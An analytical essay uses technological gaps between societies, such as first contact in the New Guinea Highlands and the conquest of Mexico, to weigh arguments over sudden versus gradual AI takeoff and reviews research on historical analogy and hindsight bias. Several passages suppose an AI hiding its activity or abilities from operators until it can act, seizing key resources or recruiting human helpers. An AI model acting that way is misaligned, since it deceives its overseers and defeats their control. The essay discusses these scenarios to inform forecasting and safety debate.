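# Technological gaps between societies as evidence about sudden and gradual change

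## What a gap between two societies can and cannot show

A technological gap is the difference in available technology between two societies at one date. In November 1930, two Australian gold prospectors, Michael Leahy and Michael Dwyer, encountered a very wide gap when they walked into the Goroka Valley in the central Highlands of New Guinea, where people farmed with stone tools. They were the first Europeans to enter the valley, according to the South Australian Museum's *Michael James (Mick) Leahy*. Decades later, Gelepet-amelaho of the valley's Seigu clan recalled that his people had decided the strangers were "probably men from the sky" (Munster, 1986, *A History of Contact and Change in the Goroka Valley*). In the early 1930s, Leahy and his brothers brought aeroplanes, steel axes, tin cans, rifles, a film camera and a gramophone into a region of about a million people, according to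 Australian Screen's page on *First Contact* (1983), a documentary about the brothers.

In the prologue to *The World Until Yesterday*, the geographer Jared Diamond describes the airport at Port Moresby, the capital of Papua New Guinea, in 2006, with New Guineans at the check-in computers and in pilots' uniforms. He writes that in 75 years the New Guinea Highlanders had gone through changes that took thousands of years in much of the rest of the world.

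People cite stories like this one when they argue about whether large transformations, especially the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), happen suddenly or gradually. The Highlands can count as evidence for either side only if it is clear what changed suddenly there, and for whom.

### Terms

The frontier is the most advanced technology in use anywhere at a given date. A follower is a society that adopts technology first developed elsewhere. Diffusion is the spread of a technology within and between societies.

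Adoption begins when a society first uses a technology, and the adoption lag is the number of years between the invention and that first use. Intensity of use is how widely and heavily the society uses the technology. A society can start using a technology long before it uses it widely. Munster's thesis includes a photograph of a Goroka woman, Tata Urakume, with an axe blade stamped with the German word "Garantie", which a Lutheran evangelist gave her in 1935. One such blade is enough to date adoption, but it doesn't show how many gardens people in the valley were still clearing with stone tools.

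Catch-up growth is fast growth in a society that can copy what the most advanced societies already have. When Diamond compares 75 years with thousands of years, he is comparing catch-up growth with invention. The Highlanders could learn writing, metalworking and money from people who already had them, whereas other societies had to invent them.

A discontinuity is a jump in a stated measure well above its earlier trend. The research group AI Impacts expresses the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human abilities) uses the example of computer chess, where ratings in 2007 jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress.

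Whether a change counts as sudden depends on how one extends the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally treats that trend as either linear or exponential. If a measure has gone 1, 2, 4, 8 and now reaches 16, the last step fits an exponential trend, but on a linear trend with the average earlier gain of about 2.3 per period, it equals more than three periods of progress at once.

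AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters of one particular brand, because the first unit would count as infinitely many years of progress. This exclusion matters a great deal for accounts of contact between societies. The number of steel axes or radios in a valley goes from none to one on a particular day, but that isn't of much interest. A useful measure has to track something people were already achieving by other means, such as the area of forest a family can clear in a week. AI Impacts expects that a really important new technology would show up in such broader measures anyway.

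Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long and how smooth it would be, with Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano arguing for a gradual takeoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky for a sudden one.

### Speed and discontinuity

A measure that has doubled every year for a decade and doubles again this year is growing very fast, but without a discontinuity. If another measure grows by 0.1% a year and then by 10% in a single year, its total gain is still small, but the jump equals about 95 years of progress at its earlier rate.

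The same distinction applies to AI that helps build better AI. AI Impacts points out that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before. But if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, it would feel much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

Participants in the takeoff debate came to see that "fast or slow" and "continuous or discontinuous" are separate questions. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* records a switch from the first pair of terms to the second. It cites Christiano's view that "merely very powerful" AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, which is a claim about the order of events. Christiano also expects years to pass between the two, but the essay does not require a gap of that length for progress to count as continuous.

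The claim that the Highlands "changed suddenly" may mean that some measure rose steeply or that it departed from its earlier trend, and either can happen without the other.

### An invented example

Suppose that technology at the frontier improves by 2% every year, and that ships from the frontier reach an isolated society whose technology is 200 years behind. Since 1.02 to the power of 200 is about 52, the society meets technology about 52 times better than its own.

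Suppose also that the society closes the gap in 40 years, at a steady rate. The frontier keeps moving, so the society has to cover 240 years of frontier progress in those 40 years. That is six years of frontier progress every year, or growth of about 12.6% a year. The table sets the society's level before contact at 1.

| Time | Frontier | Best technology within the society's reach | Technology the society uses |
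|---|---|---|---|
| One year before contact | 51.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Contact | 52.5 | 52.5 | 1 |
| 20 years after | 78.0 | 78.0 | 10.8 |
| 40 years after | 115.9 | 115.9 | 115.9 |

The technological frontier never jumps. The technology within the society's reach jumps about 52-fold on the day the ships arrive. The technology the society uses starts to climb steeply at contact, but it doesn't leap to the frontier's level in any single year. Anyone who reports that "technology" jumped therefore has to specify which of these three they mean.

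The size of the jump in years depends on how fast the society had been improving before contact. If it too had been gaining 2% a year, contact equaled 200 years of progress. At 0.1% a year, it equaled nearly 4,000. If the society had not been improving at all, the jump can't be expressed in years. The ships and their cargo are the same in every case, so a claim that contact squeezed thousands of years of progress into a few may mostly reflect slow growth beforehand.

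### Four claims

People draw at least four different claims from encounters of this kind:

1. Frontier jump: the frontier itself advances by jumps.
2. Fast uptake: a society can take up new technology fast.
3. Decisive lead: a modest lead in technology can give decisive power.
4. Felt abruptness: change can feel abrupt to those who did not produce it.

The invented example does not support a frontier jump, because the frontier in it grows at 2% a year throughout. If the frontier had instead stood still for 199 years and improved 52-fold in the 200th, the isolated society would have met the same ships with the same cargo. The encounter is equally likely under either history, so it is not evidence for one over the other. Finding out whether the frontier jumped requires records of the frontier's own progress.

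Uptake is fast in the example only by assumption. If the society had needed 400 years to catch up, it would have grown at about 3% a year, and the day of contact would have been just as startling. The size of the gap determines how much there is to learn, but estimating how quickly people learn it requires evidence on adoption and intensity of use.

There is also reason to expect uptake after contact to differ from uptake at the frontier. AI Impacts observes that a new audio player spreads gradually because it usually replaces a slightly inferior one that everybody already has. The isolated society's existing tool is 200 years behind, so the gain from switching is much larger, provided that people can afford the new tool, maintain it and find a use for it. A fast switch from stone to steel would then be a poor guide to how fast people at the frontier take up the next small improvement.

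A 52-fold gap is a large lead, so the example gives little support to the claim that a modest lead is decisive. If technology improves by 2% a year, a society five years ahead of its neighbour has technology only about 10% better. The example doesn't show whether a 10% advantage is enough to dominate anyone, or how far better technology leads to power, which may also depend on numbers, allies and disease. What counts as a modest lead also depends on the growth rate. If the best technology became twice as capable every year, a rival less than six years behind would face the same 52-fold gap. Anyone who applies a lesson from slow-growing societies to a fast-growing technology has to decide whether the lead in years or the lead in capability matters.

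The example does support the claim that such a change feels abrupt, as long as no news of the frontier has arrived before the ships. The Goroka testimony fits this claim well, but how abrupt a change feels also depends partly on when a person was born. On the day of the Moon landing in 1969, Munster was visiting village schools in the Goroka Valley, where teachers and children crowded round the radio. They seemed to him unaware that they and their parents had made perhaps a greater leap in under 40 years. The children had no memory of the valley before the strangers came.

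Change can also feel sudden without a gap between societies. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but most people would notice only the second.

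### From the example to real cases

The example also assumes that one can match the isolated society to a known point in the frontier's past, which is harder to do with real societies. A reviewer of Diamond's book in The New York Review of Books asks what had happened in the Highlands in the 75 years before 1931, or the thousand before that. Munster's opening chapter, which draws on archaeological work, gives part of an answer. People had lived in the Goroka Valley for at least 11,000 years and had moved from hunting and gathering to farming. Sea shells from the coast may have been in use there 9,000 years ago. Pottery came within the last thousand years. The sweet potato arrived less than 400 years ago and let people live at higher altitudes. These changes don't amount to steady annual growth, but the valley was neither static nor wholly cut off, and anyone who assumes that nothing changed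 there before 1930 will overestimate the jump that year.

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. As an invention, AI could be grouped with the computer, which took decades to become useful, or with the nuclear bomb, which Alexander's debaters cite as the opposite extreme. The forecast depends on which of these one includes in the class.

A confounder is another cause, present in the same cases, that could have produced the result. Munster describes gradual change in the Goroka Valley until 1943, when many hundreds of Allied soldiers occupied it because they expected a Japanese invasion. Under the occupation, men had to do forced labour and whole communities had to grow food. The occupation also left behind an all-weather airstrip and the beginnings of a cash economy. An account that credits the changes of those years to steel axes and aeroplanes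 alone omits the occupation as a possible cause.

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended in the result one wants to explain. Diamond's airport scene has this problem because it samples Highlanders who have taken up air travel and misses those who have not. It shows that some people made the whole transition within a lifetime or two, but not what share of them did. An article in The New York Review of Books raises a related concern about the wider sample, which is that the small-scale societies that survive today live mostly in marginal places and may not be typical of those that once existed.

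### Why the takeoff dispute matters

The practical stakes for AI are how much warning there would be and whether one group could pull ahead of the rest. Alexander explains that if takeoff is gradual, people will see that something enormous is under way before it becomes dangerous, and they will have time to test weaker systems and involve governments. If it is sudden, safety methods have to be ready in advance, and whoever builds the first such system may control what follows. AI Impacts likewise holds that a decisive advantage for one party arguably requires a large discontinuity, so the case for planning around that outcome depends on how likely a discontinuity is. The amount of warning depends on how the frontier moves, and the chance of one group pulling ahead depends on how much advantage a lead at the frontier gives. Frontier jump and decisive lead are therefore the claims that matter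 most in practice, but a wide gap alone supports them least.

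## How historical gaps are used in the debate over AI takeoff

### Early movers and their neighbours

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that the pioneers of each great economic transformation displaced other groups less than the pioneers of the one before. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he counts perhaps four such transformations, each of which raised the rate of growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He was responding to people who feared that a single AI in somebody's basement could become powerful enough within weeks to take over the world. His argument runs as follows:

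1. Groups that adopt a new mode of growth early gain on everyone else.
2. Their gain has become smaller with each transition.
3. The causes of that decline are still at work.
4. Advanced AI would be the next transition in the series.

He concludes that AI would produce only moderate inequality between early and late movers.

Hanson suggests three causes for the decline. One is that fewer generations now fit into the time an economy takes to double. Suppose a group keeps its lead for a tenth of a doubling time and a generation lasts 25 years. If the economy doubles every 1,000 years, the lead lasts a century, which gives the group four generations to outbreed its neighbours. If the economy doubles every 15 years, the lead lasts only 18 months.

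Another cause is that people have become better at sharing information. Farming can spread as farmers' neighbours learn it, whereas a useful inherited trait spreads only as the animals that have it replace the others, because one species can't teach it to another.

The remaining cause is that competitors depend on each other more. Britain started the industrial revolution, but Hanson says it gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much more relative to outsiders. He infers that as the world becomes interdependent on larger scales, small groups find it harder to displace others.

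Hanson admits that his point about generations would weaken if generation times changed. They probably would with AI, because anyone can copy software in minutes, and an AI with a one-day lead could go through many generations of copies. He puts more weight on information sharing and interdependence. Even so, his trend covers only four transitions, and his essay doesn't measure the early movers' gain in any of them.

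A commenter on the essay questioned whether the trend in information sharing would continue. Farming and industrial methods were hard to keep secret because outsiders could work out how to copy them, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. The commenter also pointed out that workers displaced by industry found other jobs, whereas AI could take most of the economy out of human hands. Hanson's argument mainly concerns rival human groups, but if the AI systems themselves are the early movers, the question is how humans as a whole would fare against them.

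Of the four claims, Hanson's argument addresses the one about a decisive lead, and he rejects the idea that a small group could gain one. His argument still allows for rapid change. He expected the next transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month, with many parties sharing in the growth.

### A blacksmith, a country or a continent

Hanson's argument depends on whether one compares an AI company with a single blacksmith or with Western Europe, since Western Europe arguably used industry to take over the world and no blacksmith did.

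| Unit in the industrial revolution | How it fared | If AI companies are like this unit |
|---|---|---|
| An individual, such as a blacksmith | Some individuals became rich, but none ruled the world | Some companies become rich |
| A country, such as Britain | It gained little over its neighbours | The leading companies dominate as a group but keep each other in check |
| A continent, such as Western Europe | It gained far more over outsiders | The leading company dominates everyone else |

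Hanson's explanation suggests a way to choose between the rows. If Britain failed to pull away from its neighbours because they shared its knowledge and traded with it, then the relevant unit is the area within which knowledge and goods move freely. A company whose rivals hire its staff and read its papers is in roughly Britain's position, while one that keeps its methods secret and uses its own AI to improve them is closer to the position of Western Europe as a whole. Records of the industrial revolution can't show which description fits an AI company, because that depends on how long AI companies' methods stay secret and how much the companies rely on each other.

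The comparison with a continent is also flawed, because Western Europe consisted of rival states with no common leader, and its dominance did not put one person or government in charge of the world. An AI that ran as millions of cooperating copies could combine the size of a population with the single purpose of an individual, and none of the three rows describes that case.

It may matter little to the losing side whether one power or several hold the advantage. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), cites the British colonization of Australia. Settlers with stronger technology and organization took the land of small, dispersed Aboriginal communities and treated their values and institutions as negligible. The essay suggests that an AI could gradually take control of key resources in the same way. This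 analogy requires a decisive lead but not a frontier jump.

### Brains as the precedent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who once shared a blog with Hanson, thinks the right precedent is the evolution of the human brain and mind, not farming or industry. He is interested in what happens when the mind itself changes, and people developed farming and industry without new brains. Chimpanzees, he argued in 2021, have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of their impact on the environment. Since natural selection adds only a modest number of genes at a time, he infers that a small change in design can open up many abilities at once. For example, brains that evolved to chip handaxes, carry water and outwit other people turned out to be capable of nuclear engineering.

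Hanson and Yudkowsky both count the arrival of brains and humans as transitions, but they disagree about where AI belongs among them. Hanson treats the early transitions as the start of a declining trend and extends that trend to AI. Yudkowsky thinks a new kind of mind would resemble the early transitions more than the recent ones.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson said that research on human uniqueness traces language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain, not to a clear difference in architecture. Evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view. But Yudkowsky describes a modest change with an enormous effect, so finding that the changes were modest would not refute him. It would matter more whether each improvement brought its own useful gain or most of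 the gain came with the last one.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a different reply. He points out that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or passing on culture. If a simple change could make them much better at these things, there was little selection pressure to produce it early. His general rule is that progress is continuous on whatever a process is optimizing and can be very abrupt on everything else. AI developers optimize for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to improve fairly smoothly.

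Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He argues that the differences between AI development and evolution mean AI might progress differently, but don't show that it will progress smoothly. He still considers human evolution strong evidence that such leaps are possible, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examines Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He breaks it down into two questions:

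- Could simple changes have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture? Ngo gives this 50%. By "simple" he means changes that perhaps 100,000 years of selection for culture could produce, which is much less time than separates humans from chimpanzees.
- Will AI developers continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement? He gives this 30%.

Ngo has doubts on the first question partly because culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. A steady improvement in copying would therefore make skills last longer at an accelerating rate. In that case, the jump in human abilities reflects how culture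 works rather than an oversight by evolution, and it could happen again in AI even if developers optimize for the right thing.

On the second question, Ngo notes that AI researchers have missed large ideas before, as when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. He also thinks that AI differs from most technologies because an automated training process does most of the detailed design. Developers don't understand the result well and may be unable to specify exactly which abilities they want. They might train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that its skills carry over to other tasks. Its most important abilities could then emerge as a by-product, much as human ones did.

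The growth of computing power may also affect how sudden progress is. If more computing power can substitute for new ideas, its steady growth smooths out progress. But if new ideas are worth more when there is more computing power to use them with, an idea that comes late could cause a larger jump than it would have earlier.

Christiano's reply holds only if the answer to both of Ngo's questions is yes, which has a probability of only 15% if the answers are independent. One commenter asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that he was evaluating a rebuttal to a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim, and that each layer made him less confident that the debate was still about the right thing. Another commenter thought that the target of the optimization mattered more than its quality, and that even developers as short-sighted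 as evolution would get continuous progress in usefulness if they kept selecting their systems for it.

Ngo acknowledges a point in favor of Christiano's view. An animal has to do everything it needs to survive, but people can do the tasks an AI can't yet do. An AI with large gaps in its abilities can therefore still be useful, which should make its economic impact more gradual.

The comparison with chimpanzees is an argument for a frontier jump. It suits that purpose much better than a meeting between two human societies because it concerns how a new ability first arose, whereas a contact story begins after the ability already exists. The comparison may also support a decisive lead, but whether that lead was modest depends on the measure. Yudkowsky estimates that humans were only slightly ahead in design but overwhelmingly ahead in their ability to change the world.

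### Slightly worse versions

Christiano's main argument for a gradual takeoff, from an essay of 2018, makes no use of evolution. He argues that:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power.
3. Radical change will therefore begin before the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

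He turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. On this view, growth would for a time be far above anything in the recent past but still well below its eventual peak.

Yudkowsky accepts the first premise but says it can be true without supporting the argument. For example, the first nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it became critical. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower.

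He spends more effort on the second premise, arguing that a system with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. He says that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. The effect also depends on thresholds in the outside world. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait, because they would catch it if it acted. If a slight improvement then let it hide everything, it would have reason to act, and its behaviour would change completely.

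Yudkowsky also doubts that economic output would reflect the intermediate stages. People can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would add little while approval and manufacturing still take much longer. He expects economic growth to stay normal until a sufficiently powerful AI kills everyone, so he rejects Christiano's prediction of a four-year doubling. Another decade of normal growth could therefore mean that powerful AI is far away, but it would also fit Yudkowsky's view that growth will stay normal until shortly before such an AI arrives.

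Christiano reads the case of the Wright brothers differently. Their aeroplane had to improve a lot before it mattered economically, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. He thinks that valuable technology usually takes a lot of work, and that larger returns attract more people to that work. He therefore thinks a small group is unlikely to find a simple idea with an enormous immediate payoff in a field where many people are already looking.

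Yudkowsky agrees that most things take a lot of work. But he says Christiano's conclusion also requires assuming that the decisive system costs something like $100 billion, that several parties invest $10 billion first, and that the smaller investment already buys a large share of the benefit. If any of these assumptions is false, there may be no valuable intermediate product.

Hanson's view of innovation fits better with Christiano's. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that most innovation consists of many small improvements and that big ideas usually need many smaller ones to make them work. His examples included the best locomotives since about 1800, whose largest jumps in performance made up only a small fraction of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo was a jump but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He thought a sudden takeoff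 in one place was possible but that Yudkowsky overestimated its probability.

If Christiano is right, a frontier jump is unlikely, and so is a decisive lead that depends on one. Encounters between distant societies can't test his argument, because the less advanced society never sees the slightly worse versions that came before the other society's technology.

### Cheat codes and levels

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared two possible kinds of history to computer games. In one, somebody discovers a cheat code that makes them emperor until everyone else starts using it too. Life is then more or less normal for another 50 years, until the next cheat code. In the other, players advance gradually. A level-100 character completely outclasses a level-1 character, but no character is a god compared with those one level below.

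Bensinger thought that both sides would grant three points, though he asked for corrections:

- Human history looks more like the well-designed game than like a series of cheat codes.
- General intelligence has taken over the world once already, when humans did it, so it isn't absurd to think that machine intelligence could do the same.
- AI will arrive in a world that already has science and civilization, as humans did not. This is some reason to doubt a takeover but isn't enough to make the idea absurd.

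He was puzzled that Christiano's side could accept all this and still regard a sudden takeover by an obscure project as "bonkers". He could understand such confidence if it came from a detailed theory of how intelligence works, but not if it came only from the general observation that large industries miss few big discoveries. Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, replied that the rarity of sudden, high-impact discoveries in other fields is evidence about AI, even if nobody knows why they are rare.

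Most accounts of contact between societies involve a large technological gap, which could arise through either gradual or sudden change. Distinguishing the two requires comparing societies with similar technology. If societies with slightly better technology regularly overwhelmed those just behind them, that would be evidence that small advances can bring sudden, large gains in power. Daniel Kokotajlo makes roughly this argument in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, where he maintains that the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents' but not hugely so.

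A cheat code requires a frontier jump, a decisive lead, and others being slow to copy it. But if villagers can go from stone to steel in a few years, rivals may also be able to copy an AI breakthrough quickly, provided they can get hold of it. The same example can therefore make change look sudden and a monopoly look less likely.

### What a four-year lag is worth

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how long competing states took to match each other's strategic technologies, including nuclear weapons and rockets. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own within four months. Bostrom compares such lags with how long a takeoff might last. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader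 will probably finish before the rival has started. If it lasts decades, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time.

A lag in years can correspond to very different leads in capability. If capability doubles every D years, a leader who is L years ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. For a lag of four years, this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
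|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 times |
| 4 years | 2 times |
| 1 year | 16 times |
| 6 months | 256 times |

This calculation assumes that the lag stays at four years however fast the technology improves. Hanson's point about generations instead assumes that the lag is a fixed fraction of the doubling time. Four years is about 27% of a 15-year doubling time. If the doubling time fell to one year and the lag stayed at 27% of it, the follower would be a little over three months behind, and the leader would still be only 1.2 times as capable as the follower.

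Much of the disagreement about decisive lead is over whether the lag between leader and followers would shrink as progress accelerates. It would shrink if followers could use the same faster tools as the leader, buy the same equipment and learn from published results. It would stay the same, or shrink less, if it depended on things that AI doesn't speed up, such as building factories or getting permits, or if the leader kept its best systems to itself. Lags in acquiring bombs and rockets roughly indicate how long determined states took to catch up in the mid-20th century, but neither side's technology was doubling every few months then, so they don't show what happens to the lag when progress accelerates.

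A large lead in capability does not necessarily give power over others. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that democracies must win the race to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. It may have been unable to, since it had few bombs at first, or unwilling. If it was unable, the case counts against the claim that a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon is decisive. If it was unwilling, the case is weak evidence of how a leader with fewer scruples, or an AI with goals of its own, would act.

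### The Aztecs and the guns

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with his colleague Nate Soares. Its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", is about a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. As Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, recounts, the chapter likens humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing guns. The argument has roughly three steps:

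1. A superintelligence would develop technology that people don't know to be possible.
2. When groups with very different technology have met, the less advanced group has usually faced weapons it could not have foreseen.
3. Humanity should therefore expect to lose, even though nobody can say in advance how.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between "easy calls" and "hard calls" about the future. Predicting that a strong chess program will beat an ordinary player is an easy call, while predicting its moves is a hard one. They consider humanity's defeat an easy call and the choice of weapon a hard one. They use the Aztec comparison to explain why failing to think of a plausible weapon is little reassurance, since being unable to imagine a gun did not make an Aztec any safer.

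The comparison is good evidence that the change would feel abrupt, at least in the sense that people can't foresee what a much more advanced opponent will use against them. It also assumes a decisive lead, but one that comes from a very wide gap. How such a gap would open between humans and AI is a separate question. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, says the book answers whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. The Aztec case can't help answer that, because the Spaniards arrived with their advantage already in place.

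Quirk finds the chapter strong and agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less convinced that it would certainly choose to. Others object to how the book argues. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own AI work has drawn accusations that it will destroy the world, complain that the book offers parables and analogies where they expected evidence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, says that many of its examples don't quite make sense. The objection is only partly fair to the Aztec comparison. A single case is enough to show that people can lose to something they did not foresee, but the second step of the argument is that they usually do. Showing that would require a count of encounters, including those in which the less advanced side held out.

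The Aztecs' problem also went well beyond guns. According to *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, when the Spaniards entered his lands, the Aztec ruler Moctezuma II didn't know who they were, what authority they represented or how many more might follow, and he had to weigh them against the enemies he already had. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* stresses that Hernán Cortés, who led the small Spanish force, allied with the empire's discontented subject peoples. If the alliances mattered more than the guns, the conquest is a better warning about an AI that recruits human helpers than about one that invents unimaginable weapons.

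People also disagree about how wide the technological gap was in the conquest of Mexico. Yudkowsky and Soares use the conquest to illustrate what happens when one side has technology the other could not have imagined. Kokotajlo uses it to show that a small force can win with technology that is only somewhat better. Both can be right only if they are measuring different things, such as how novel the weapons were and how much effect they had in battle. For example, a gun can be completely unfamiliar to the people facing it but have limited effect because it is slow to reload.

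Europeans had been making and improving guns for well over a century before Cortés sailed, but the Aztecs saw none of that development. By contrast, people can observe AI systems as they improve, and some of them are building the systems. If progress goes as Christiano expects, they will encounter many slightly worse versions of a powerful system before the system itself. That advantage would largely disappear if the crucial improvements happened within days, or if an AI hid what it could do until it no longer needed to.

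## Research on reasoning from historical cases

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from the conquest of Mexico than Kokotajlo does. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people draw such lessons, mostly using cases from war and diplomacy. Some of their work is about how people reason from the cases they remember, and the rest is about what a few cases can show even to someone who thinks clearly about them.

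### Cues that bring a war to mind

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich, in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), asked political science students what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which a dictatorship threatened a small democratic neighbour. He varied details that had no bearing on the right policy. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials were briefed in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the US Secretary of State during the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version, which echoed the Second World War, recommended stronger intervention. Yet the two groups didn't differ in how closely they thought the crisis resembled either war.

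Gilovich's students had no information beyond the invented briefing. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four experiments, with a total of 1,282 participants, on real events whose outcome was still open. In the first two, participants read about either the harsh Treaty of Versailles of 1919 or the conciliatory Munich Agreement of 1938, along with the lesson that it had helped to cause the Second World War. They then read that the United States had been either uncompromising or conciliatory towards Iran in the nuclear negotiations, and they estimated how Iran would behave. Participants who applied the lesson to Iran should have expected a bad outcome from conciliation after reading about Munich and from harshness after reading about Versailles. On average, participants showed neither pattern, and only those who knew little about current events leaned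 that way.

In the third experiment, participants read either that American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001 or that they had prevented something worse. Ghilani and colleagues report that this difference changed forecasts about a later campaign against Islamic State, but their adjusted and unadjusted averages point in opposite directions, so the result is in doubt. The fourth experiment, on Kosovo and Catalonia, showed no effect. Across all four experiments, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was 0.24 standard deviations among participants whose knowledge of the current situation was one standard deviation below average.

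In the first two experiments, knowledge of the current situation, rather than of the past event, seemed to protect people. This is a problem for forecasts about advanced AI, because nobody has seen a takeoff and even specialists know little about the situation they are applying the precedent to. But participants who knew more may also have differed in other ways, so the experiments don't show that their knowledge was what protected them.

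Historical comparisons have a clearer effect on trust in the person who makes them. For *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) surveyed 4,444 Americans about imaginary crises set in 2030. In one, China invades Taiwan and the president responds with force. Some respondents read only about the decision, while others also read that the president had compared the invasion to Hitler's demands before the Second World War. Across three studies, a historical analogy made respondents 7.4 percentage points more likely to think that the president had chosen the best strategy.

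Those figures are relative to a president who gives no reason. Blair and colleagues found no distinguishable difference between the Munich analogy and an appeal to expert advice, although the analogy did better than an appeal to gut feeling. Analogies also raised favourable views of the president's competence, intelligence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points, but raised the expectation that the policy would succeed by only 7.8. The journal version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), has the same main conclusions. These results don't measure whether the analogies were good, since there was no real outcome to check them against.

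### Knowing how it ended

People who study a past encounter between societies usually know who won. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing the outcome affects judgement. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their tactics, while the older British commanders had fought only on the plains.

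One group read just this account. Four other groups read the same account with a last sentence that gave one of four outcomes as the true one, so three of those groups received false information. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been in light of the account. Among the English-speaking students, the averages were as follows:

| Outcome | Estimate without an outcome | Estimate by students who read that it had happened |
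|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, reading that an outcome had happened made it seem more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Among the Hebrew-speaking students, those who read of a British victory rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11.

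Learning an outcome can be a good reason to change an estimate. In Fischhoff's example, a judge who knows that the Gurkhas won two of four identical wars can reasonably raise their estimated chance of winning after hearing that they won a fifth. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. The Gurkha war was a partial exception, with a clear rise for only one of its four outcomes. Fischhoff saw no reason for this except sampling error, but it was the only war in the set and the closest of his cases to a colonial conquest.

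Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had occurred.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiment have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the version in which people try to ignore the outcome and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tried the same version with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's register of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The two failures may not be separate, since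 both studies added a test for depressive symptoms and describe their main result in almost the same words.

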